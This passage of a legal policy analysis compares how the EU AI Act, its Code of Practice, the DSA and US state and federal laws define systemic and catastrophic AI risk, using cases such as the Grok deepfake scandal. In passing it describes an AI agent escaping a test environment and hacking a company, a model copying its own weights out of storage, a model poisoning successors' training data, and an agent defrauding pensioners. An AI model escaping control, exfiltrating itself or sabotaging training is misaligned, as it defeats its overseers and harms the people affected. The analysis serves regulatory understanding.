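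Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), which commented on the third draft, accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk but asked the drafters to move the other three risks on the compulsory list to the list of further risks, at least until a review in two years. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent that had escaped from a test environment hacked Hugging Face. If the drafters had strictly required established evidence, they might have removed loss of control from the compulsory list about a year before the hack.

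The drafters deleted the practical criteria in March, explaining that these might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances. The same draft thus removed discrimination from the list and some of the criteria that had supported including it. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), objected that the new list departed from the international scientific report, which included risks to fundamental rights. That objection was strong under the coverage criterion, but it would be weaker today because the report's 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy. A list that depends on outside documents can change when the scope of those documents narrows, even if the danger hasn't changed.

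Only the coverage criterion clearly remains in the final Code, which mentions "international approaches" among the reasons for choosing the four specified risks.

### Code or guidelines

In a note in the second draft of the Code, the AI Office suggested that some of the selection criteria, and the lists of risks themselves, might fit better in its own guidelines. It acknowledged that, under the Act, codes of practice should help identify the types and nature of systemic risks. But it called systemic risk "a fundamental notion" that must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code.

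If a provider refuses to sign the Code and leaves manipulation out of its assessment, the Commission can't accuse it of breaking the Code and has to argue from Article 3(65) that manipulation is a systemic risk. If the Code's list of risks were in guidelines instead, it still wouldn't bind providers, but they would all have access to the Commission's interpretation beforehand.

The Code also has advantages. The Act gives codes this task, and outside experts wrote this one after several rounds of public comment. Companies that sign the Code accept its list, which makes disputes about the list's meaning less likely.

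The list stayed in the Code. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 mainly cover which models and companies have duties. On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The AI Office can still publish its own interpretation, and signatories have agreed to read the Code in line with any guidance it issues.

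### How the final Code divides up the definition

The final Code's first appendix, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, splits the definition in Article 3(65) into separate conditions. The part on the nature of risks lists three of the four conditions as "essential characteristics": the link to high-impact capabilities, the impact on the Union market, and the spread along the value chain.

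The drafters split the remaining condition in two. The five interests became the types of risk, and reach became one of six "contributing characteristics", along with features such as speed and irreversibility. A signatory therefore starts its search for risks from the five interests, even though reach alone might meet the condition under the Act's wording.

Another contributing characteristic is that the risk increases with a model's capabilities. This counts against the reading of "specific to" that compares the level of risk in newer and older models. If "specific to high-impact capabilities" meant that better models increase the risk, the drafters would have had little need to list the increase separately. But they may only have wanted signatories to consider how steep the increase is, and the Code can't change the meaning of the Act in any case.

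Under Measure 2.1, specified risks enter the assessment automatically and other risks go through a process. A model that writes software for hospitals and railways shows how the process works:

1. The signatory lists risks that its model might pose to the five interests. Faulty code could disrupt hospitals and trains, so it belongs on the list under the example of critical sectors.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. In this case, the sources include unreliable performance and the number of businesses that use the model.
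3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The provider has to ask, for instance, whether companies now give the model critical work that they wouldn't have given to an older one.

In the first of these steps, the signatory must consider incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The AI Office can therefore get every signatory to consider a new risk without amending the Code, although a signatory may still conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

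From then on, faulty code and cyber offence go through the same stages. The signatory develops scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The two differ again under Measure 4.1, when the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define risk tiers for cyber offence, but for faulty code it may use other criteria, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, if tiers are unsuitable.

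The drafters reached this rule in stages. In the second draft, they wanted every identified risk to have tiers, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable, and companies to use a comparable scale where possible. In March, they made tiers compulsory only for the named risks and dropped the common scale. The European Commission's third draft gives examples of what an unacceptable tier might be. In the example for cyber offence, a model can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. In the example for loss of control, a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data.

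In the final Code, signatories must define tiers by capabilities, though they may add other measures. Capability tiers suit cyber offence but not discrimination, where the problem is what a model tends to do. A signatory also no longer has to name an unacceptable tier. It needs at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if the model reaches the highest tier, the signatory can add another above it. The signatory must still justify its decision and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but it has more freedom to change what counts as unacceptable.

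Signatories must also decide whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. Risks without tiers count towards this decision, but the Code has no method for combining measures as different as a rate of coding errors and a capability for cyber-attacks.

### Choices for anyone drafting such a list

The simplest way to write a code based on a statute that lists interests is to copy the list. A code that repeats the Act's five interests can't omit anything they cover, and nobody can accuse its drafters of rewriting the law. But an engineer can't test for "society as a whole", and two companies might examine entirely different dangers under that heading.

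Naming risks gives engineers something to test and lets regulators compare the results. But somebody has to connect each risk to the law, and a company may assume it has finished once it has dealt with every risk on the list. The drafters tried to prevent this assumption in the third draft's preamble, where the European Commission notes that providers remain responsible for systemic risks even where the Code contains no specific measure. The final Code combines both methods, which protects against omissions but leaves each signatory to make most of the connections between risks and the law.

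Drafters must also decide whether the list of risks should be closed or open. With a closed list, companies know how many specialists to hire, and regulators can easily see whether a company has skipped a risk, but the list goes out of date. An open list can include new risks, but it is hard to prove that a company should have thought of a risk that nobody had named.

Frequent updates could make a closed list safer. In the third draft, the drafters recommended a review every two years and a faster procedure for emergencies, and they repeated both recommendations when they published the final Code. But because the Code is voluntary, a company that dislikes a newly added risk can decline to sign the update, so the open part of the list is still useful.

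Compulsory assessment sets a common minimum and prevents a company from ignoring a risk because the results might be embarrassing. It also takes a lot of time and expertise. The final Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating a model for most systemic risks. At 20 days per risk, one team working through the four specified risks in turn would need 80 business days. If the third draft's twelve examples had also been compulsory, it would have needed 320, which is more than a working year. Several teams could work at once, but each would need expertise in its subject, and they would spend some of their time on risks that the model barely affects.

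When assessing a risk is optional, a company can concentrate on the dangers its own model poses, but it has a financial reason to find few of them. The effects may also outlast the code. The joint letter that CDT published warned that the third draft would be a poor basis for future technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights without indicating where to start investigating.

The final Code takes a middle course. Signatories must search for risks to all five interests, but only four risks automatically require full assessment. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, welcomed the Code for addressing a wider variety of systemic risks than earlier versions. The Code does require a wider search, but the number of risks that every signatory must assess in full didn't increase after March.

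### Sorting the examples

The third draft did sort its examples by interest, although it used three headings for the five interests:

- Public health, safety or public security: critical sectors, major accidents and critical infrastructure.
- Fundamental rights: freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented.
- Society as a whole: the environment, non-human welfare, financial stability, democratic processes, and illegal, hateful or false content.

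Gaps are easier to see when examples are sorted under headings. All three examples under the first heading concern accidents or infrastructure, not illness, so a reader looking for public health would quickly notice that it had no example of its own. The final Code adds public mental health but puts its examples in a single list, which a reader has to sort before checking whether each interest has any.

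Sorting can make an overlapping risk seem to belong in only one category. The drafters warned in March that some of the examples overlapped and that companies shouldn't duplicate their work where they did. A company might take that too far by assigning false content to the team that handles risks to society as a whole and never checking whether false medical advice endangers public health. The drafters didn't explain why they removed the headings, but this problem may have been one reason.

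Providers can use the March draft's headings as a rough but incomplete guide to the final list. Nine of the final twelve examples appeared in that draft in much the same form. Two of the nine, major accidents and critical sectors or infrastructure, came under a heading that combined three interests, so the draft doesn't show which of the three they threaten. The final Code also merges sexual images with illegal and false content, though the March draft put them under separate headings.

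The other three examples are public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. Mental health is easy to place, but economic security is not. The closest example in March, financial stability, was under society as a whole, whereas recital 110 of the Act mentions economic security together with public security. A company that treats dependence on a foreign supplier as a threat to public security may examine whether hospitals would keep working if the supplier withdrew, while one that treats it as a harm to society may look at prices and jobs. Both would be following the Code, but the AI Office would have trouble comparing their estimates.

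A table that allowed each example to appear under several interests would keep most of the benefit of sorting without implying that every risk belongs under only one. The AI Office could publish the table as guidance, and signatories wouldn't have to sign anything new.

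## Other lists of harm in EU law

A company that has sorted its risks under the five interests may have to sort them again for other EU rules. The AI Act contains two more lists of harm, one for high-risk systems and one for serious incidents. The EU's product-safety law and the Digital Services Act (DSA) each have their own list.

### Five lists side by side

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or border control, protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act names the high-risk uses in annexes, so these three categories don't determine by themselves which systems are covered. They are mostly used to decide exemptions. For some of the listed uses, a supplier can sometimes avoid the main duties by documenting that its system poses no significant risk of harm to any of the three.

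The list of serious incidents is more concrete. Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
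- serious harm to property or the environment

An older list, for product safety, is in Regulation 2019/1020, the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets national authorities inspect products on sale and remove dangerous ones. The list covers health and safety in general, health and safety at work, consumers, the environment, public security and any other public interest that EU product laws protect.

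The DSA's list applies only to the largest online platforms and search engines, as Peers (2026) explains in a summary of the law. Under Article 34, these companies must assess systemic risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, the rights of the child and consumer protection
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
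- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

In the table, "implied" means that an interest has to come in through a broader item.

| Interest | Systemic risk (AI Act) | High-risk trio (AI Act) | Serious incidents (AI Act) | Market Surveillance Regulation | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Named, as public health | Named | Named, for a single person | Named | Named |
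| Public security | Named | No | Only critical infrastructure | Named | Named |
| Fundamental rights | Named | Named | Named, if someone breaks a law protecting them | Implied | Named |
| Property | Implied by safety | Implied by safety | Named | Implied by safety | No |
| Environment | Implied by society as a whole | No | Named | Named | No |
| Consumers | Implied by fundamental rights | Implied by fundamental rights | Implied by fundamental rights | Named | Named |
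| Minors | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Elections and public debate | Implied by society as a whole | Implied, in part, by fundamental rights | No | No | Named |

Some of these differences change the outcome of a case. If an AI system opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant and kills every fish in a river but hurts no one, the provider may have to report a serious incident even though the trio covers the event poorly. If a shopping assistant steers ten million people towards products that cost €3 more than necessary, product-safety law names the people affected as consumers, but the AI Act doesn't.

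Naming minors means a company has to look at harm to children separately, even though public health already includes children's health. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are minors, and a new feature harms one in 50 of them but no adults. The rate of harm across all users is one in 1,000, which a company could easily overlook or dismiss.

The Market Surveillance Regulation also has a catch-all category, "other public interests", but it is narrower than "society as a whole" because it covers only interests that product laws already protect. This is a useful precedent for interpreting "society as a whole" through interests that legislators have recognised elsewhere.

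The AI Act borrows the regulation's definition of a product presenting a risk but shortens its list of harms. Under Article 79, an AI system presents a risk only to the extent that it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority that objects to the shopping assistant would therefore do better to use consumer law.

### Incidents that aren't systemic, and the reverse

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely give his elderly mother. The answer is wrong and she dies. If the systemic-risk rules cover the model, its provider must report a serious incident, because one death is enough under Article 3(49). But the death doesn't show that the model poses a systemic risk, which under Article 3(65) must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market.

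The difference is justified because a single death can reveal a fault that will kill other people, so regulators need to hear about it before anyone knows how common the fault is. If providers had to report only deaths that were part of a systemic risk, they would have to finish investigating before they could report, even though the report is meant to start the investigation.

The opposite case is harder to justify. Suppose that over five years, most people come to read the news through AI summaries that are accurate but consistently framed in the most divisive way. Voters grow more hostile to each other and stop believing that their opponents argue in good faith. This could be a systemic risk to society as a whole, but it never becomes a serious incident, because nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed and no one has broken a law.

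Like the definition, the reporting form fits this case poorly. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* requires signatories to give the incident's start and end dates, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events that led to the harm. A gradual change in public debate has no obvious start date, and each summary contributes very little to it.

The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems mentions such harm but does not make it reportable on its own. Providers of these systems must also report a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries. The Commission gives the functioning of democratic institutions as an example of a shared interest, alongside public health and the environment. But it adds that a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, which must involve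 one of the harms listed in Article 3(49).

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one event. Its counterexamples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between sellers. The paper recommends that the guidance recognise harm that comes from interactions between systems and builds up over time. That would help with tracing causes but not with the news summaries, because the list of harms would still omit damage to public debate.

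The gap matters because signatories use past incidents to identify future risks. If the AI Office receives 200 reports of deaths and none about public debate, a reader of its files could conclude that public debate is safe. Legislators could add harm to democracy to Article 3(49), but a duty to report within days only works for events that someone can notice. Regular surveys of how people use models for news and politics would probably reveal more than incident reports.

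### How the Commission reads the list

The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft guidance in September 2025, according to its *AI Act* (2025) page. The draft expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. But the definition in Article 3(49) also applies to those incidents, so providers of these models can still learn from the draft how the Commission understands the definition.

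The Commission interprets "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure strictly. Its examples include destroyed equipment that cannot be replaced quickly, contaminated soil, and lost patient records that cannot be reconstructed. The four-day power cut in the earlier hospital example might not qualify. If the attackers only switched the network off and engineers later switched it back on, the disruption was serious but reversible. The provider would still have to report any deaths, but would have ten days instead of two.

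The text doesn't require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious, but in the draft the European Commission says that only infringements which "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" should be reportable. It gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that called for no action.

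This interpretation has some support, since the defined term is "serious incident" and the OECD's equivalent definition refers to a serious violation of human rights. But the EU's legislators put "serious" in every other item and left it out of this one. If police wrongly arrest one man because of a facial recognition error, the draft's large-scale test would probably exclude the case, though the statute's wording might well cover it. A model provider would be taking a risk by relying on the draft here, because the Commission wrote it for other companies.

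The draft also covers indirect causes. If a model misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient is harmed, the model has indirectly caused the harm. The test is whether the harm would, or probably would, have been avoided without the model's error. A company therefore can't avoid the duty just because a person made the final decision.

The Commission published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information the Code requires. The template helps a company describe an incident, but the company still has to decide whether one has occurred.

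### Two, five, ten and fifteen days

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but sets no fixed deadline. The Code sets deadlines in days, most of which match those in the Act's *Article 73* for high-risk systems.

| What happened | Code, for models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
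|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Not listed |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that learns in March that its model contributed to a death in January has ten days from the discovery to report it. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The signatory then updates its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

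Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but its deadlines apply to hardly any systems until the postponed high-risk rules take effect. The duty on model providers doesn't depend on those rules.

The Code's five-day item, serious cybersecurity breaches, has no counterpart in Article 3(49). It includes cyber-attacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, meaning that someone steals the files containing the model or the model copies itself out of secure storage. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as happened in 2026, the breach could fall under this item even if the agent damaged nothing.

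Some breaches would fall under the statutory list anyway. An attack that exposed medical records might infringe data protection law, and one that destroyed a substation might irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Theft of a model alone is harder to fit under the list. The Commission's draft treats damage to property as serious when the owner can no longer use the property as intended, but copying a model leaves the original intact. The theft also harms nobody's health until someone uses the stolen model.

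A signatory could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report the theft. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict, and the Act defines a serious incident without mentioning cybersecurity. But that reading would make the five-day deadline largely meaningless, and signatories have agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose. The better view is that they accepted an extra duty when they signed. A company that hasn't signed has a much stronger argument for not reporting a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

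The drafters had a good reason to go beyond the statute here. Nobody can get a stolen model back, and the thief may wait months before using it. If the AI Office learned of the theft only after someone had died, the report would come too late to warn the people who might be attacked.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X released a feature that let people edit posted images with Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. Users asked it to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and the results appeared on X. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the surge in these images began on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and X didn't restrict the feature until 8 January.

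The Decoder gives a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which it attributes to the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. These totals don't establish the legal status of individual images, because a sexualised picture doesn't always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

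The restrictions didn't end the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Instructions for getting round the safeguards were circulating publicly.

#### Under the Digital Services Act

The images easily fit most of the DSA's list. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks from adding Grok to its platform. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission named illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Privacy, dignity and the rights of the child fall under fundamental rights. The images fit poorly only under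 the heading for elections and public security, although sexual fakes of politicians might discourage women from standing for office.

The DSA doesn't require a risk to be "specific to high-impact capabilities", as the AI Act does, so X can't defend itself by showing that people could already make fake nudes with older software. It had to consider what would happen when it gave such a tool to its users, who numbered 112 million a month in the EU when the Commission designated the platform in 2023.

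But the DSA also relies on companies to assess themselves. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system, though X might argue that a chatbot is a separate product from a social network. Vergnolle's argument is strongest for the version of Grok that posts its replies directly on X.

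Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and order it to change or disable a feature. The Commission had not announced an outcome more than ten months after opening the investigation. Authorities in Ireland and the United Kingdom have also opened formal investigations into AI-made sexual images, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

#### Under the AI Act's three lists

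Such images threaten all three interests in the high-risk trio, as legislators later acknowledged in the Digital Omnibus. In January 2026 that threat had almost no legal effect, because the trio matters only for listed uses. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the stand-alone uses, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Making pictures for social media isn't among them, and Grok isn't a safety component of a machine or a toy.

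A signatory to the Code must consider such images, but they are hard to classify as a systemic risk because much weaker models can make them too. The number of images rose suddenly because X placed an editing tool next to every photograph and published the results. If a separate, smaller image model did the editing, the systemic-risk rules might not cover that model.

The images fit the list of serious incidents better, and could be a reportable incident without being a systemic risk. Making and publishing a sexual image of an identifiable person may infringe data protection law, which protects fundamental rights, and more than a million images would satisfy even the Commission's large-scale test. Under the draft guidance, a psychological illness that disrupts a victim's daily life is serious harm to health. EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content* reports that the Commission told reporters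 on 5 January that it was examining the images, and xAI could hardly have been unaware of them by then. If the model was covered, the Code's 15-day deadline would have passed on 20 January.

#### Under product-safety law

The Market Surveillance Regulation's references to consumers and workplaces don't help much here, because most of the people harmed weren't using Grok. They were bystanders, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. "Health and safety in general" can include bystanders, and dignity or privacy could count as another public interest that the AI Act protects.

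The regulation mainly adds enforcement powers. It gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems the office supervises, including the power to carry out inspections and order a system's withdrawal. These powers are useful only if the system breaks a rule, and until December 2026 the AI Act had no rule aimed at such images.

### The new ban and what it leaves out

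The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not ban these systems. The Council and Parliament each added a ban during the 2026 negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, covers systems that make child sexual abuse material and systems that make intimate images without consent.

Inadequate safeguards put a general-purpose tool such as Grok in breach only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes. The provider must also respond when people find ways around its safeguards. Public instructions like those *Wired* found would therefore count against a provider that did nothing about them.

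The ban avoids most of the other lists' classification problems because nobody has to show that the harm is systemic, that it affects the Union market or that only advanced models can cause it. But the ban covers only a precisely described kind of image, and many of the Grok pictures may fall outside that description. The European Parliament and Council exclude realistic, partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A fake picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini would probably be lawful under the ban, even though such pictures were a large part of the scandal. X would still have to consider them under the DSA, whose heading on gender-based violence doesn't depend on how much skin is visible.

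The ban also does little about private users, because it prohibits use only by a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph for fun isn't a deployer, so the victim has to rely on criminal law or a claim for damages.

Labelling rules help the victim even less, because a picture can still humiliate the person in it even if a label stops people from believing it is real. Under the AI Act, companies must mark AI-generated images so that software can detect them, and systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*.

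Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban or should have enforced the DSA more vigorously. The DSA already gave the Commission a way to act against X, and the ban can't apply to what Grok did in January. But the two laws are not substitutes, because only the ban covers a small company that sells a nudification app and has no large platform.

### Which Act comes first

When a large platform builds an AI model into its service, both the AI Act and the DSA can apply. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if the platform manages its risks under the DSA, regulators should presume that it has also met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. Loss of control may be one such risk, because the DSA has no category for a model that nobody can shut down.

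This presumption saves a company from writing two reports about the same danger, but it works badly if the DSA report is incomplete. X's reports didn't assess Grok, so they gave no basis for presuming that anyone had dealt with the risk. The presumption is also weaker when a platform uses another company's model, because the platform knows its users but may know little about how the supplier trained and tested the model.

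The 2026 amendments kept the order but made it less strict. Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus calls the DSA's risk assessments, precautions and audits the "first point of entry" for AI systems built into very large platforms, but adds that the AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. An incomplete DSA report therefore doesn't protect a company from the new ban.

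The amendments also made the AI Office the only authority that enforces the AI Act against the provider of a system built into a very large platform. With some exceptions, the same applies when one corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The version of Grok on X and the separate Grok website would therefore both come under the AI Office if they run on xAI's own model. National authorities that suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and it has four months to say whether it will.

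The Commission also enforces the DSA, but under recital 32 it may use information obtained under one Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If DSA investigators obtained internal messages showing that X knew its safeguards were failing, the AI Office might have to request the same messages under its own powers. The authorities must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, so that the total stays proportionate.

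## Laws that define harm by deaths and damage

Several American laws on advanced AI models set a threshold of harm, in casualties or money, and list a few ways a model might cause that much harm. They don't list interests such as public health. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and a bill in Congress takes the same approach.

### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

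The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

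- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count towards the same total, so an attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 41 would pass the threshold of more than 50. Property damage is counted separately, so an attack that seriously injures 50 people and destroys property worth exactly $1 billion falls just short of both thresholds. Damage to intangible property can count, but a fall in share prices doesn't.

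The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a higher threshold than California's law. It covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury for 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced this with California's definition, almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according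 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also uses a threshold of 50 people and adds mandatory annual outside audits. Most of its duties begin in 2028. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the property threshold as $1 million, probably an error for $1 billion, since the article describes the law as mirroring the other two.

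### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The approach goes back to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused "mass casualties". It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. A catch-all category covered other comparably grave harms to public safety and security. SB 53 dropped that category and replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number of casualties.

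The definition also had heavier consequences in SB 1047. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. SB 53 also focuses on the largest models, but it mainly requires disclosure, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

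An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators halved it to 50 while weakening much of the rest of the bill. Nothing about AI makes 50 the right figure, and a company could reasonably see it as a product of negotiation.

The reason for the list of causes is clearer, because the committee's analysis of the final bill relies on the idea of "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. It describes each listed cause as something that used to require expert knowledge. The AI Act also separates the risks AI adds from those that already existed, by limiting systemic risks to those "specific to" high-impact capabilities. California's legislators compared AI with older technology once,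 when they chose the causes, whereas a provider in the EU has to make that comparison for every risk that the Code doesn't specify.

SB 53 also partly settles which baseline to use. It excludes risks from information only if that information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion by showing that an older chatbot gives out the same recipe for a nerve agent.

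### Federal bills

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It keeps the single-incident rule and the thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available".

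Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. According to Trahan's office, the bill would bring the subject of the three state laws under federal control.

Under the FRONTIER Act, unlike the AI Act and SB 53, a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives a year. If its developer expects medical uses of the model to save 200 lives a year, it could argue that its precautions are adequate. Government-licensed independent organisations would review the largest developers'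 precautions, but the Act's definition of adequate precautions doesn't include a method for measuring benefits.

A September Senate draft would instead impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft is closer to the EU's method, because it names things people want protected. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it would require audits for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, and it includes bills on children's safety online and on the unauthorised use of a person's voice or face.

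### Sixty deaths in one attack and sixty in separate conversations

Suppose a group uses a frontier model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. The attack meets every part of California's definition. Under the AI Act, it threatens public health, safety and public security, and signatories to the Code must assess the risk of such an attack because it is a CBRN risk.

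Suppose 60 people kill themselves over a year, each after long conversations in which a chatbot encouraged them to. (The evidence on how often this happens is poor.) The most natural reading is that these are 60 separate incidents with one death each, so none comes near the threshold, no matter how many such deaths there are.

A lawyer could argue that the single incident was the faulty update that made the chatbot worse, because SB 53 doesn't define "incident" and directs courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. But the argument would probably still fail, because the model also has to do something on the list of causes. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but a different one from murder or assault.

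Under the AI Act, each suicide is a matter of safety, and together they may threaten public health. The provider might still conclude that the risk isn't systemic, but it should send the AI Office a serious-incident report on every death the model led to. California's rules would probably not require any reports. They cover a single death if it results from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, but a chatbot that talks to users as its developer intended is still under control.

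The attack arguably deserves different treatment, because sixty people poisoned in one morning can overwhelm a city's hospitals, and nobody can correct the mistake before the last victim dies. When deaths occur one at a time, the developer can change the model after the first few, and families can sue. This depends on somebody noticing the pattern, which is less likely if nobody has to report the deaths.

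The meaning of "incident" also affects whether financial losses count as catastrophic. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, tricks 100,000 pensioners into transferring $12,000 each. If the whole campaign is one incident, the loss is $1.2 billion and the risk is catastrophic, but if each theft is a separate incident, the largest loss is $12,000. The result could also change if criminals approved each transfer, because the agent would then be acting under human oversight, although the victims would lose just as much.

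### A manipulated election with no deaths

If a foreign government used a frontier model to hold millions of deceptive conversations with voters, and this changed the result of a national election, SB 53 would not treat it as a catastrophic risk, however many voters were deceived. Nobody would have died, no property would have been damaged, and deceiving voters isn't among the listed causes. If markets fell by $50 billion after the fraud came to light, the loss in share values wouldn't count.

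If the model had altered the electoral register by hacking it without supervision, that would have been on the list. But the harm would be too small to qualify unless the attack also injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage.

Under the AI Act, this is a clear example of harm to society as a whole. It also counts as harmful manipulation, so every signatory has to assess the risk in advance, even though the Act's list of serious incidents may not cover the event if it happens.

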